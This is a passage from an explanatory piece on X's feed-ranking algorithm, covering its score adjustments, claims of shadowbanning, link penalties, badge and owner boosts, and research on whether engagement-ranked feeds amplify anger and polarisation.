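The weighted sum isn't the final score. X applies several further adjustments, most of which don't depend on what a post says. (The bonus for mutual followers works differently, because it changes a weight inside the sum. It doesn't multiply the whole score by four, and a friend's post that Ana is unlikely to reply to gains little from it. If the puppy photo and the cycle lane complaint both came from mutual followers, the bonus would add 0.15 to the photo and 0.60 to the complaint.)

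The discount for repeated posts by one author leaves the highest-scoring post at its full score and gives each later one a smaller share:

multiplier = 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5ⁿ

Here n is the number of posts by that author already ranked higher. The second post keeps 62.5% of its score, the third 43.75% and the fourth about 34%. The share never falls below 25%, so a frequent poster can still appear several times if their posts score well enough.

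People who post for a living often take this as a reason to space out their posts. *X published the real rules of reach* says that the discount applies only when two posts land in the same batch, minutes apart. It is right that the discount applies only within a batch, but each batch is specific to a viewer, and its posts need not have been published minutes apart. Posts can stay eligible for up to 48 hours, so for someone who opens X once a day, an author's morning and evening posts could easily compete in the same batch.

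Another adjustment multiplies a post's score by 0.75 if it comes from an account the viewer doesn't follow, so it needs a third more points to tie with a post from a followed account. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* notes that the same discount applies to replies and reposts by accounts the viewer does follow, so only their original posts are exempt. X has also written a version for new users with a multiplier of 0.00001, which would fill their feeds almost entirely with posts from accounts they follow, but it was off by default in August.

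Here is how these two adjustments could change the order of four posts in Ana's feed. The scores are invented.

| Post | Score from the sum | Multiplier | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbour's first post | 0.20 | 1 | 0.200 |
| Neighbour's second post | 0.18 | 0.625 | 0.113 |
| Stranger's post | 0.16 | 0.75 | 0.120 |
| Cousin's post | 0.13 | 1 | 0.130 |

The adjustments move the cousin's post from last to second, and the neighbour's second post drops to last. The same rules apply to every account, but the cousin might mistakenly think the algorithm favours family, and the neighbour might mistakenly suspect a penalty for complaining about cycle lanes. Separately, some accounts have had boosts of their own.

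The discount for strangers multiplies the scores of the angry and calm versions of a post by the same number, so it shrinks the gap between them without changing which scores higher. The August gain of 0.014 from anger becomes about 0.010.

When a post's negative forecasts outweigh its positive ones, X compresses its score into a narrow band just above zero, below every post with a positive total. More predicted irritation then lowers the post very little, because it is already at the bottom.

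X also places some little-seen posts higher than their forecasts alone would. In August a post could qualify if it had fewer than 1,000 views, was less than a day old, and came from an author with fewer than 1,000 followers. The system could lift one such post to around 15th or 16th place in a viewer's feed, which showed about 35 posts at a time in the August code. X varied some of the settings between groups of users in experiments. By December, according to Mick, X had extended the lift to authors with up to 50,000 followers, but only for viewers who read the post's language. Early likes help decide which new post gets the place, so likes still matter for small accounts, despite the common complaint that they are now worthless.

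The lift addresses a weakness of ranking by forecasts. The model has little data on a new post by an unknown author, and a post that nobody sees can't collect the reactions that would improve its forecasts. Showing the post to some people provides that data, but takes a place that a better-tested post would have filled.

Finally, X reorders roughly the top 150 posts for variety, accepting some lower-scoring posts to avoid a run of near-identical ones. The balance is controlled by a setting that ranges from 0, where only variety counts, to 1, where only the scores count. In August X had set it to 0.65. If ten people Ana follows all post angrily about the same referee, this step could remove several of their posts from her feed, even if she is likely to reply to all of them.

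## Does the feed secretly favour some accounts and hold back others?

Many users suspect that feeds treat some accounts specially. They say that staff have quietly restricted an account, that X demotes links to other sites, that paying increases reach, or that the owner's posts get a boost. Each of these would be a rule outside the engagement score, so evidence for it would come from code or internal records, not from a drop in someone's views.

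### What an outsider can check in X's code

Bekavac and Mayer systematically searched for rules like these in the code that X released in 2025, and published their audit in November 2026. The audit doesn't cover the rewritten system that X began publishing in January 2026, or the weights that followed in August.

Reading all 615,000 lines of code from the beginning wasn't realistic, so they worked backwards from the finished timeline. For each decision that affects what users see, they found the component that makes it, then traced where that component gets its information. They stopped when they found the origin in the published code or reached something X had withheld. They also checked that the running system could run each piece of code, and graded their findings by how much an outsider can learn about each one.

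| Grade | What an outsider can see | Example | Dead ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| I, fully inspectable | The rule and its numbers | The 48-hour limit on a post's age | 0 |
| II, parameter-dependent | The rule, but not the numbers in use | The discount for posts from strangers | 3 |
| III, interface only | That another system gives an answer, but not how | Labels for spam or violence from Grok, the language model of Musk's company xAI | 6 |
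| IV, opaque | Only a name | A list of "evergreen" posts | 4 |

A dead end is a point where running code depends on something X left out of the release. The 13 dead ends include the two ranking models, the working values of the 30 weights, the definitions of Grok's labels and the source of the gold and grey badges. Most decisions about what to remove and how to rank the rest depend on components in the two lowest grades. The 2025 code is therefore enough to prove some kinds of favouritism, but not to rule them out.

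Finding a rule in the code doesn't prove that X uses it. X had left a lot of 2023 code in place, with 36 references to settings that no longer exist. One old rule helped verified authors reach strangers, and someone who found it in a text search could easily have reported a privilege that the 2025 system never applied.

### Is shadowbanning real?

Shadowbanning an account means limiting its reach without telling the person who runs it. Twitter has shadowbanned accounts by that definition. In 2020, it warned on a help page that it might show some accounts' tweets only to their followers if its software detected abusive or spammy behaviour. In 2023, it described limiting reach as an existing practice and admitted that it had "not historically been transparent" about when it did so.

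X's *Our range of enforcement options* lists the ways X may restrict a post's reach: removing it from search results or from the For You and Following timelines, pushing it down among the replies, or leaving it visible only on the author's profile. In April 2023 X began putting public labels on posts it had restricted for breaking its rules, which means those restrictions are no longer shadowbans. It later reported labelling more than 700,000 posts under its policy on hateful conduct.

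People often make the stronger claim that the company hides posts because of the opinions in them. X's *About specific instances when a post's reach may be limited* denies this. Fortune (2023) reports that after Musk bought Twitter, he accused its previous managers of shadowbanning and gave selected journalists internal records of executives discussing visibility limits. Such records can prove that staff limited an account. To show that the reasons were political, we would also need to know how staff treated accounts with different politics that behaved the same way.

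Around the same time, Musk promised an update that would tell users whether Twitter had shadowbanned them, why, and how to appeal. X began testing a partial version in August 2026.

### What "Under the Hood" shows

The tool, called Under the Hood, lets users download a list of the labels X put on their account and posts in the previous calendar month. In the pilot, X offered it to some accounts that were at least a year old and had posted at least ten times that month.

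Roboin Blog's *I tried X’s official shadowban checker, “Under the hood”* (2026) reproduces one of these reports. In July 2026 X labelled 2 of the blogger's 383 posts as possible spam and did not label the account. The report doesn't identify the two posts. Even if nobody had seen either one, that could hardly explain a general fall in views that month. In September X added restrictions based on local law to the reports. Hutchinson (2026), in *X shares more insight into penalties impacting post reach*, says users can now see whether X withheld a post after a legal demand, and in which country.

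The spam label kept the blogger's two posts from being recommended to people who didn't follow the account. X applies stricter rules to these recommendations than to posts from followed accounts. There is a reasonable case for this, since followers have asked to see an account's posts, while X chooses which posts to show them from accounts they don't follow.

The label's internal name is "SPAM_HIGH_RECALL". A spam detector with high recall catches most spam, but usually raises more false alarms. Suppose 100 of 10,000 posts are spam, and a detector catches 95 of them but also flags 200 legitimate posts. About two thirds of the flagged posts are legitimate. Deleting all 295 would be hard to justify, but a company might accept hiding them from strangers.

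But for an author who depends on strangers, this could remove most of a post's audience without followers noticing anything wrong. A high score wouldn't help because, according to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, the August 2026 code ranks posts and selects 50, then runs its visibility checks before showing 35.

X may still be ranking an account's posts lower even if a report on the account lists no labels. A post gets no label if the model merely predicts that people will ignore it. Onyx Digital's *Demoted, but not labelled* (2026) also describes a gap in the code that handles replies, which would hide some demotions from a tool that lists only labels. When the system gives a reply the lowest possible ranking score, it normally adds a label too. It records the score without the label if the reply's author has a grey badge, which X gives to government bodies and officials, or a high "page rank", apparently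 a measure of reputation.

This is the reading of one blogger, who studied the code but hadn't been able to try the tool, and only X knows how often it happens. It also runs against the usual suspicion, because the accounts X could demote without a record are the prominent ones. The code favours those accounts in other ways. Their replies skip the check for coordinated spam, and that check doesn't cover spam under posts by people with fewer than 1,000 followers.

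### Facebook's demotion of posts that break no rule

In November 2018, Facebook announced a broader kind of demotion, because posts get more engagement as they come close to breaking the rules. In *A Blueprint for Content Governance and Enforcement*, Zuckerberg argued that moving the limit wouldn't help, because engagement would also rise just short of the new one. Facebook would instead train software to recognise borderline posts and distribute them less the closer they came to breaking the rules.

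Suppose a mild post scores 0.10 and a version that barely stays within the rules scores 0.20. If Facebook multiplies the second score by 0.4, it falls to 0.08, and the author does better with the mild version. The multiplier has to shrink faster than engagement grows, or provocative posts will still score higher.

This rule is evidence that Facebook had found a learned reward and was trying to counter it. Zuckerberg said Facebook had already made the change for photos close to the limit on nudity. The policy was public, but someone whose post came near the line could still lose reach without knowing it or breaking any rule, which many people would call a shadowban.

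### Does X penalise links?

People who post on X are often told to put links in the first reply, because X supposedly holds back posts that contain them. Houghton (2026), in *X Opens Algorithm*, tells musicians that links to sites such as Spotify trigger automatic penalties. The article presents this as a finding from the August code, but cites no code and refers readers to another blog.

Bekavac and Mayer list no general link penalty among the components of the 2025 code, though they don't claim to have covered everything. The closest match is a 2023 filter against links to competitors, which NYU's CSMaP thought might apply only to posts from accounts the viewer didn't follow. The 2025 system no longer runs it. The August 2026 weights apply to what viewers do, not to what a post contains, so a link penalty would have to be a separate rule. The only such rule described so far that mentions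 links is the "negativity" penalty for abnormal numbers of clicks, which X had switched off as of December.

Posts with links may still do badly. PPC Land argues that X's newer model can learn to rank them lower without anyone programming it to, and cites a post that got 3,670 views with a link and 65,400 without one. It attributes the whole difference to the link. A single pair of posts can't establish that, because one repost by a popular account could have produced the same gap. The mechanism is still plausible. In October 2025 Nikita Bier, X's head of product, said that links get low reach because the web page covers the post and people forget to like it or reply.

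This example of how that could work uses the August weights and invented forecasts for Ana. One version of a post contains a full news story, and the other links to it.

| Forecast for Ana | Weight | Full text | Adds to score | Link | Adds to score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 2% | 0.010 | 1% | 0.005 |
| Reply | 5 | 0.4% | 0.020 | 0.2% | 0.010 |
| Seconds spent viewing the post | 0.004 | 20 | 0.080 | 5 | 0.020 |
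| **Total** | | | **0.110** | | **0.035** |

The version with the link gets about a third of the score, even though no rule penalises links. Ana may spend ten minutes enjoying the article, but that time doesn't count as viewing the post.

Moving the link to a reply could help under either explanation, so success with it doesn't prove there is a penalty. A better test would be to publish many pairs of posts, with a link in one post of each pair chosen at random, and compare both the model's forecasts and the views. If the forecasts were equal and the posts with links still reached fewer people, something other than the score would be responsible. The cause also affects what X would need to change. It could simply delete a rule, but to correct a learned effect it would have to give posts credit for what happens after the click.

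### Does paying for a badge buy reach?

In 2023, Twitter's feed favoured paying subscribers. The code Twitter released that March multiplied the score of a subscriber's post by 4 for viewers who followed the author and by 2 for those who didn't. Among accounts a viewer followed, a subscriber's post therefore needed only a quarter of the predicted engagement to tie with a non-subscriber's. Subscribers could also reach strangers even if nobody in the viewer's network had liked the post or followed the author, which was normally required. By July the code had a smaller boost for creators eligible to sell subscriptions, multiplying their scores by 1.1 for followers and 1.3 for others.

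Bekavac and Mayer found that by 2025 X had removed these boosts or left them in code that no longer ran. The badge could still matter indirectly, because X passes an author's badge status to the ranking model, which may use it to raise or lower its forecasts. The model could learn to raise them if subscribers' posts tended to get more replies in the training data, perhaps partly because of the old boosts, or to lower them if viewers often muted subscribers. X also still used an older service for push notifications that puts subscribers' posts first by default.

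The European Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025, partly because the badge's design misleads people into thinking X has verified an account. The decision didn't concern ranking, so it isn't evidence of a boost.

Subscribers, who pay for a badge, probably post more and try harder to attract an audience than other users, so comparing the two groups' average views won't show whether the feed favours subscribers. Bekavac and Mayer suggest asking X for the model's scores on matched posts with the badge switched on and off. That would isolate the badge's effect on the score, though X could still favour subscribers elsewhere, for example in the settings it uses for viewers who pay.

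### Does X favour its owner?

The best evidence is a February 2023 Platformer report, *Yes, Elon Musk created a special system for showing you all his tweets first*. Schiffer and Newton wrote that Musk was unhappy when his Super Bowl post got fewer views than President Biden's. About 80 people worked on the problem, and engineers changed the system to boost Musk's posts by a factor of 1,000, which they lowered soon afterwards. Musk called reports of unusual boosting false and pointed to his own figures for likes and views.

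People inside the company described a specific rule, a cause and a date, which is much stronger evidence than a user's impression that Musk's posts are everywhere. But their description covers one episode and doesn't show that a boost still exists.

When Twitter published its code six weeks later, readers quickly found a label called "author_is_elon". Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published* quotes the computational social scientist Gregor Wiedemann as saying that earlier code revealed a preference for Musk's posts. The label didn't raise any scores. As NYU's CSMaP explains, it fed statistics about Musk's posts to Twitter's platform for experiments, along with similar statistics for lists of prominent Democrats and Republicans. Twitter soon deleted this code from the public release.

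Counting the owner's posts could give Musk an advantage even if nobody has told engineers to protect his reach. If they can see that a proposed change would reduce Musk's views, they may hesitate to launch it. His views would then in effect be a launch metric, and he would benefit from the changes that engineers abandoned. The code shows that Twitter collected the numbers, but not how anyone used them.

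Researchers outside the platform have also looked for signs of a boost. Graham and Andrejevic's *A computational analysis of potential algorithmic bias* (2024) found that views of Musk's posts rose by 138% and reposts by 238% from around 13 July 2024. Donald Trump survived an assassination attempt that day, and Musk endorsed him. A new boost would cause a sudden jump, but so would a famous person making the news, so we can't tell from the timing which explanation is right.

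The 2025 code also contained a political label. When X turns the feature on, Grok marks posts as left, right or neutral. According to comments in the code, X uses the labels only for statistics, and Bekavac and Mayer found no filter, multiplier or model input that used them. They couldn't tell what systems outside the release do with the statistics.

### Promotion by hand

TikTok staff have chosen individual videos to promote, a practice known inside the company as "heating". Emily Baker-White revealed it in the Forbes article *TikTok's Secret 'Heating' Button Can Make Anyone Go Viral* (2023), using internal documents and interviews with current and former employees. Staff could push a video into people's For You feeds until it reached a chosen number of views. TikTok used heating to attract influencers and brands, and some employees misused it to promote their own accounts or those of people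 close to them.

According to an internal TikTok document, heated videos accounted for 1% to 2% of all daily views. TikTok replied that promoted content made up about 0.002% of videos in For You feeds in the US. If both figures described the same market and TikTok's counted distinct videos, the average heated video would have received 500 to 1,000 times as many views as the average video. The figures may not be comparable, but they show how a company can promote very few videos and still decide a noticeable share of what people watch.

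Heating confirms that predicted engagement doesn't always explain why a video goes viral. Even by the higher figure, at least 98% of views went to videos that staff hadn't heated, so an unsuccessful creator is more likely to have lost out to the ranking than to staff heating other videos.

X's "evergreen" list contains posts that can qualify for extra routes into the feed, but the release doesn't show whether people or software choose the posts. The extra routes for the main feed were off by default in the 2025 code.

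### How much can published code settle?

Some researchers think X's releases do harm by looking more open than they are. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, told Engadget that the January 2026 code gave "a pretense" of transparency because it suggested that outsiders could use it to audit the system. Ruggero Lazzaroni of the University of Graz pointed out that X had published the code to run the algorithm but not the model it needs. Wiedemann thinks a bias no longer has to appear in the code, since the model can learn it from what people react to.

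X said it left the weights out of the January release "for security reasons". In August it published them, and Keith Coleman, its vice president of product, told TechCrunch that outsiders could run some of the systems themselves, including the ranker, according to Slashdot. That answers part of the objection, but PCWPlus' *Most már megnézheted, hogy az X algoritmusa visszafogta-e a posztjaidat* (in Hungarian) reports that X still withheld the instructions it gives Grok and some of its rules for detecting abuse, so that people couldn't use them to evade moderation.

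Narayanan argues in a 2023 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that the risk of gaming isn't in principle a reason for secrecy, because platforms can detect gaming and make their systems more resistant to it. This argument is more convincing for ranking weights than for spam filters. X's published code already shows that its check for coordinated spam ignores a thread with only one suspicious post, which spammers could exploit.

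Published code also goes out of date. Social Media Today's *X shares new insights into transparency and shadowbanning* (2026) says X never updated its 2023 release despite Musk's promises. Bekavac and Mayer, however, count two substantial updates, in July 2023 and September 2025, which is few for a system that X said it would change every day or two. In January 2026 Musk promised new code every four weeks, according to PPC Land (2026). X missed that schedule at first but has come closer to it since August.

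Nobody outside X can confirm that it runs the published code. Bekavac and Mayer recommend that X release its working settings, mark which code is live, and match each release to a dated version of the real system. In the EU, approved researchers can also request internal data under the Digital Services Act, which requires large platforms to assess the risks of their recommendation systems. Logs would be especially useful because researchers could use them to see which rules acted on a particular post.

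Musk has a fair point when he says that no other social media company publishes its ranking code. Outsiders can at least look for a link penalty or a badge boost in X's code, but they learned about heating on TikTok only because someone leaked the documents.

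## Do engagement-ranked feeds show more anger than people want?

Researchers outside the platforms have used real users' feeds to test two popular claims about the ranking, "it wants outrage" and "it shows you what you want". Both could be true for someone who enjoys angry posts.

### Ten posts from each feed

Milli and colleagues collected feeds from 806 American Twitter users between 11 and 27 February 2023. A browser extension copied the first ten posts in each person's ranked feed and hid the page while it worked. At the same time, the researchers fetched the ten newest posts from the accounts that person followed. Participants then saw all the posts shuffled together and said how angry, sad, anxious or happy each author sounded, how the post made them feel, and whether they wanted Twitter to show them posts like it. For political posts, they also said whether the post was hostile to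 the other side and whether it changed how they felt about that side.

The results are in standard deviations, which measure how far ratings typically lie from their average and give questions with different scales a common unit. Anger rose by 0.47 standard deviations. If participants could only call a post angry or not angry, and called 20% of the time-ordered posts angry, one standard deviation would be 40 percentage points. A rise of 0.47 standard deviations would then take the share of angry posts from 20% to about 39%.

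| Ranked feed compared with time-ordered feed | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed, all posts | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed, political posts | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader, all posts | +0.27 |
| Happiness felt by the reader, all posts | +0.12 |
| Hostility towards the other political side | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about the other side | −0.17 |
| Reader wants posts like this, all posts | +0.06 |
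| Reader wants posts like this, political posts | −0.18 |

On this evidence, Twitter's ranking amplified anger compared with a chronological feed, especially in politics. Readers tend to see more outrage in a post than its author felt, but they would do so for both feeds. The results were similar when the language model GPT-4 labelled the posts.

The evidence gives much less support to the claim that the feed shows people what they want. If readers wanted half of the time-ordered posts, a rise of 0.06 would mean that they wanted 53% of the ranked ones. For political posts, the fall of 0.18 would lower the share from 50% to 41%. Twitter's own experiments had shown that people spend more time on the ranked feed, but people said they wanted its political posts less than the time-ordered ones.

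The researchers expected the ranked feed to leave readers happier and less angry, since platforms keep the changes that bring people back. Readers were happier, but also angrier, sadder and more anxious.

As with any comparison of whole feeds, some of the extra anger may have come from the shortlist rather than the score. The study also took place in the month when engineers reportedly boosted Elon Musk's posts. Participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general. The accounts they followed partly reflected the ranking's past recommendations, which could have made the two feeds more alike. If so, the study understates the effect of ranking.

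### Ranking by what people say they want

Milli and colleagues then built a third feed from the same posts, about 20 per person. They scored each post 1 if the reader wanted posts like it, 0 if the reader was indifferent and −1 if the reader didn't want them, then kept each person's top ten, breaking ties at random. This feed contained less anger, sadness and anxiety than Twitter's ranked feed, and more happiness, and was less partisan and less hostile. So participants wanted less anger than the ranking gave them.

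However, readers mainly wanted fewer attacks on their own side. Removing those accounted for nearly all of the fall in hostility, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common. Suppose Ana's 20 posts include two that insult her party and two that insult its opponents. If she rejects the first pair and asks for more like the second, ranking by her answers halves the hostility in her feed, and the remaining insults all target her opponents. Readers' feelings about the two sides didn't differ significantly between this feed and Twitter's.

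With only three possible ratings, many posts tied, so the researchers tried breaking ties differently, by putting the less hostile post first. The feed then showed much less hostility towards the other side, without showing readers more posts from their own side. The result might be better still with a larger pool of posts, since Twitter had picked about half of these for engagement, and polite posts from political opponents may have been rare among them.

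People can also say what they want from a feed in terms of general values. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2026), Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues reordered people's X feeds by 19 basic values, such as caring, achievement and tradition. A language model labeled each post with the values it expressed, and participants set how much each value counted. In blind comparisons, participants could tell the reordered feed from X's original, though less easily when they had adjusted several values at once.

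Across 188 feeds, the two orders had an average agreement of 0.06, on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. A company therefore can't assume that ranking by engagement will also serve the values people say they hold. The low agreement doesn't make X's order bad, since sorting posts by length might agree with it just as little.

A company that ranked by stated preference might lose some clicks. According to *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, people were more likely to choose, and to enjoy, recommendations based on what they actually pick than recommendations based on what they would ideally pick. But with the second kind, they felt their time was better spent and were more willing to pay for the service and use it again. A company that measured only clicks would therefore choose the system these people were less willing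 to return to. Platforms also have far less data for predicting stated preferences than for predicting likes, because users answer few surveys.

### Do people reply to what they dislike?

*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) uses the same 19 values to study what X amplifies. In September and October 2024, the researchers surveyed 715 American users about their values and collected their "Following" and "For You" feeds. They then examined which posts from followed accounts were more likely to appear in "For You".

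The researchers ranked the values by their importance to each person and compared that ranking with two others, using a correlation that runs from 1 for the same order to −1 for the reverse. The correlation with how often each value appeared in posts from accounts the person followed averaged 0.30, so people tended to follow accounts that shared their values. The correlation with how strongly X amplified each value averaged −0.15, so X tended to amplify the values that people ranked lower. This mismatch was larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04). In a repeat of the study, the correlation was −0.20 for Democrats and slightly positive, at 0.04, for Republicans.

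A negative figure means the ranking moved the feed away from people's values, but the feed can still largely reflect them. Suppose 60% of the posts from accounts Ana follows express caring, which she values most, and 10% express tradition, which she values least. If the ranking changes those shares to 57% and 13%, it has worked against her values, but she still sees far more caring than tradition. Participants thought the feed was closer to their values than it was.

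The study didn't measure anger. The values that gained most were following rules, security and tradition, and both a calm post about a village festival and a furious one about immigration can express tradition. Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) nevertheless presents the finding as X's algorithm wrongly treating outrage as interest, and Gault's article calls the amplified posts ragebait.

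Epstein and colleagues offer a reason to think quarrels are involved. They compared people's values with the values in the posts those people reacted to over the next 24 hours.

| Action | Match with own values, Democrats | Match with own values, Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Repost | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Like | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Reply | −0.07 | 0.06 |

People liked and reposted what fitted their values, but their replies had almost no relation to those values. For likes and reposts, these figures don't support Stanford HAI's statement that users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with. However, in the weights Twitter published in 2023, a reply counted 27 times as much as a like. If Democrats reply to posts they object to, the model could learn to show them more such posts, which would bring more replies.

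This explanation is plausible but rests on little data. The analysis used 961 reactions from 149 people, and only about 65 of those reactions (6.8%) were replies. Epstein and colleagues say the mechanism still needs an experimental test.

Better support came from Nikita Bier, by then X's former head of product, after Gault's article appeared. He wrote that "the largest contributor of seeing ragebait was the reply predictor", and that staff had known angry replies were leading people to see more of it. He said that in July 2026 X gave the reply prediction a "15x boost" for friends' posts, and that this cut ragebait to roughly a tenth of its previous level. The boost is probably the bonus for mutual followers in the August code. That bonus raises the reply weight from 5 to 20, so the 15 may be the amount added rather than a multiplier. Raising friends' posts could reduce ragebait by pushing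 strangers' posts down the feed.

Bier gave no data and didn't define ragebait. But as a former executive, Bier had little reason to invent a flaw in the product, and the account describes the same kind of learned reward that Facebook's staff had suspected in their own formula.

### Would different weights help?

Li and Gao study a problem related to angry replies, the spread of posts that link to unreliable websites. They treat replies and quotes as thoughtful reactions, because people have to write something, and likes and retweets as quick ones. In their view, the flaw in X's score is that it trades reactions off at a fixed rate, which lets likes and retweets make up for missing replies. Their conclusion is nearly the opposite of cutting the weight on replies, which looks like the obvious remedy if angry replies are the problem.

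They tested this in a simulation, because outsiders can't change X's real score. They trained their own version of the 2023 ranking model on tweets about the 2024 US election, then scored 2,500 tweets linking to low-credibility sites and 2,500 linking to high-credibility ones. Tweets with higher scores got more simulated views, and so more simulated reactions.

Li and Gao tried 2,083 combinations of weights. About 74% of them moved views towards the low-credibility tweets, as did halving the reply weight. The weights X published in August 2026 made no significant difference. The most effective combination counted only quotes, which would produce a very different feed.

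They had much more success with what they call a gate. It multiplies the whole score by a number between 0 and 1, which is low if the model predicts few replies and quotes:

gated score = score × gate, where gate = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(points from replies and quotes − threshold) ÷ steepness))

In this invented example, three posts tie under the 2023 weights, and nobody is likely to quote any of them. The threshold is 0.2 and the steepness setting is 0.05.

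| Post | Points from likes and retweets | Points from replies | Score | Gate | Gated score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rumour about a celebrity | 0.165 | 0.135 | 0.300 | 0.21 | 0.064 |
| Report on the council's budget | 0.030 | 0.270 | 0.300 | 0.80 | 0.241 |
| Insult aimed at cyclists | 0.030 | 0.270 | 0.300 | 0.80 | 0.241 |

The gate ranks the rumour lower, as intended. But it treats the insult the same way as the budget report, because it responds to how many replies the model predicts, not to their content. Facebook's 2018 formula also treated comments as meaningful, and it favoured arguments as a result. Epstein's figures and Bier's remarks also cast doubt on the idea that a reply is usually a sign of thought.

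Li and Gao's own data suggest that the gate would do little about anger. Retweets made up a slightly larger share of the reactions to tweets with angry or disgusted language than to other tweets, but the difference was less than a quarter of that for tweets with low-credibility links.

Their result about unreliable links could still hold, since it depends on which posts get replies and not on why. They tried three other ways of dividing the reactions into quick and thoughtful, and the gate worked each time. The benefit is modest, though. With a fairly strict threshold, the share of views going to low-credibility tweets fell by about 8%, for example from 22% of views to a little over 20%. On the real platform, these tweets already averaged only about a third as many views as tweets with high-credibility links.

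The explanation is also less secure than the result. In the simulation, giving likes and retweets a weight of zero achieved only 7% of what the gate did, though it should have fixed most of the problem if the trouble is that they stand in for missing replies. As a check, Li and Gao also built a gate that responded to likes and retweets instead. Judging by their figures, it had about two thirds of the original gate's effect. Much of the benefit may therefore come from the gate's steepness. Low-credibility tweets already scored somewhat lower on average, and a steep penalty for low scores makes that small disadvantage larger.

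### Switching the ranking on and off

A feed can show people more anger without changing what they think of their opponents, so researchers have also run experiments that measure attitudes.

*How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports the three-month experiment with time-ordered feeds on Facebook and Instagram, run in cooperation with Meta during the 2020 US election. On Facebook, people on the time-ordered feed saw fewer posts with uncivil language or slurs, so ranking had been showing them more incivility, much as it showed Twitter users more anger. But on both platforms, people on the time-ordered feed also saw more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources. Participants' political attitudes, including their dislike of the other party, didn't detectably change.

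Critics later objected that Meta had introduced emergency measures against misinformation around the election, while the experiment was running. The ranked feed may therefore have contained less misinformation than usual. If so, the study could have overstated how well ordinary ranking kept out untrustworthy content and missed some effect on attitudes.

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, suggest another reason why switching off a ranked feed might change nothing. In the summer of 2023, without X's help, they paid 4,965 American users to stay on either the ranked or the time-ordered feed for about seven weeks. Roughly a quarter already used the time-ordered feed, so the researchers could study the effect of turning ranking on as well as off.

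Turning ranking on moved people's views to the right. They gave higher priority to issues such as immigration and crime, and were more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. Of those who turned it on, 41% had a negative view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, compared with 33% of those who stayed on time order. Across all the questions about policy and current events combined, views shifted by 0.12 standard deviations. Turning ranking off had no significant effect on any of these views.

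The difference may come from the accounts people follow. X's ranking showed more posts by political activists and less than half as many from news organisations, and it raised conservative posts more than liberal ones. People who moved to the ranked feed began following more conservative activists. Posts from those accounts would still appear if people later switched back to a time-ordered feed. But people who had chosen time order may differ from other users in ways the researchers couldn't measure, such as wanting more control over what they see.

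This can't fully explain why the Facebook experiment found no change in hostility between the parties, because Gauthier and colleagues found no change either, even when they switched ranking on.

### Moving only the hostile posts

Two other experiments kept people on ranked feeds but changed the order of the posts. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,256 X users during the 2024 election campaign for *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, later published in Science. A language model identified political posts that expressed at least four of eight attitudes, including hatred of the other party, support for political violence and opposition to compromise. For a week, an extension moved such posts far down some people's feeds and added more of them to other people's.

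People who saw fewer hostile posts ended the week 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party than a comparison group, on a scale from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). People who saw more ended it 2.5 degrees colder. The researchers estimate that each change equals about three years of the long-term US trend in these feelings. In short surveys inside the feed, people also reported about five points less anger out of 100 if they saw fewer hostile posts, and about five points more if they saw more, but the emotions people reported after the experiment did not differ significantly.

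Removing about 91% of the hostile posts had no significant effect on time spent, likes or reposts. Most participants in both experiments said they hadn't noticed any effect on their experience of X. These people apparently didn't need the hostility to keep using X, at least for a week.

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports a longer test with 9,386 people on Facebook, Reddit and X between September 2024 and February 2025. It compared the platforms' own rankings with five alternatives. One ranked posts higher if they showed qualities such as compassion and reasoning, and lower if they contained insults or moral outrage. Others added news or replaced some political posts with ones likely to interest both parties.

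Averaged over all five, the gap between how warmly people felt towards their own party and towards the other shrank by 1.5 degrees. Daily use fell by about 22 seconds on Facebook and 12 on Reddit, but rose by 19 on X. The increase on X is hard to explain if its ranking already held people's attention as well as any ranking could, through outrage or otherwise.

Participants in the five groups also reported slightly worse experiences on social media, by 0.04 standard deviations, so people won't necessarily like a gentler feed. The decline was concentrated in two groups, one that got extra news and one that got posts defying political stereotypes, so people may have disliked the unfamiliar material. The group that saw less outrage had no significant decline.

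### Why the results differ

Switching to a time-ordered feed changes many things at once. On Facebook, it reduced uncivil content but increased political and untrustworthy content, and the effects of these changes on attitudes could have cancelled out. Piccardi and colleagues changed only the amount of hostile political content, which makes an effect easier to detect.

Participants were also chosen because they saw a lot of political content. Their feeds had to contain at least 5% political or social posts, and the average was 32%. About a third of those posts counted as hostile, or one in every nine or ten posts overall. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* reports that only a small proportion of what people saw on Facebook in 2020 was explicitly about politics or news. In that experiment, reducing posts from like-minded sources also reduced uncivil posts, again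 without a detectable change in attitudes. Most people's feeds may have contained too little hostility for its removal to matter.

Timing explains some of the remaining difference between the studies. Milli and colleagues asked how people felt about the other side right after each post, while Guess and colleagues asked about attitudes weeks or months later. Anger that fades within a day would show up in the first kind of survey but not the second, as happened in Piccardi's experiment.

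The studies' findings also seem to conflict on whether hostility draws engagement. Stray and colleagues cite a field experiment in which toxic content increased engagement. Piccardi and colleagues found that political posts got more engagement than other posts, but that hostile political posts got no more than moderate ones. Milli's largest effect, 0.75 standard deviations, was for anger among political posts. Twitter's ranking must therefore have somehow picked out the angrier political posts, rather than just showing more politics and the anger that comes with it, as Piccardi's result might suggest.

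One possible answer is that Piccardi's participants mostly saw posts that X had already ranked highly. A moderate post may have needed a good joke or a famous author to rank that highly, while a hostile post could have done so through hostility alone. Moderate and hostile posts would then draw similar engagement in the feed, even if hostility had helped the hostile ones reach it.

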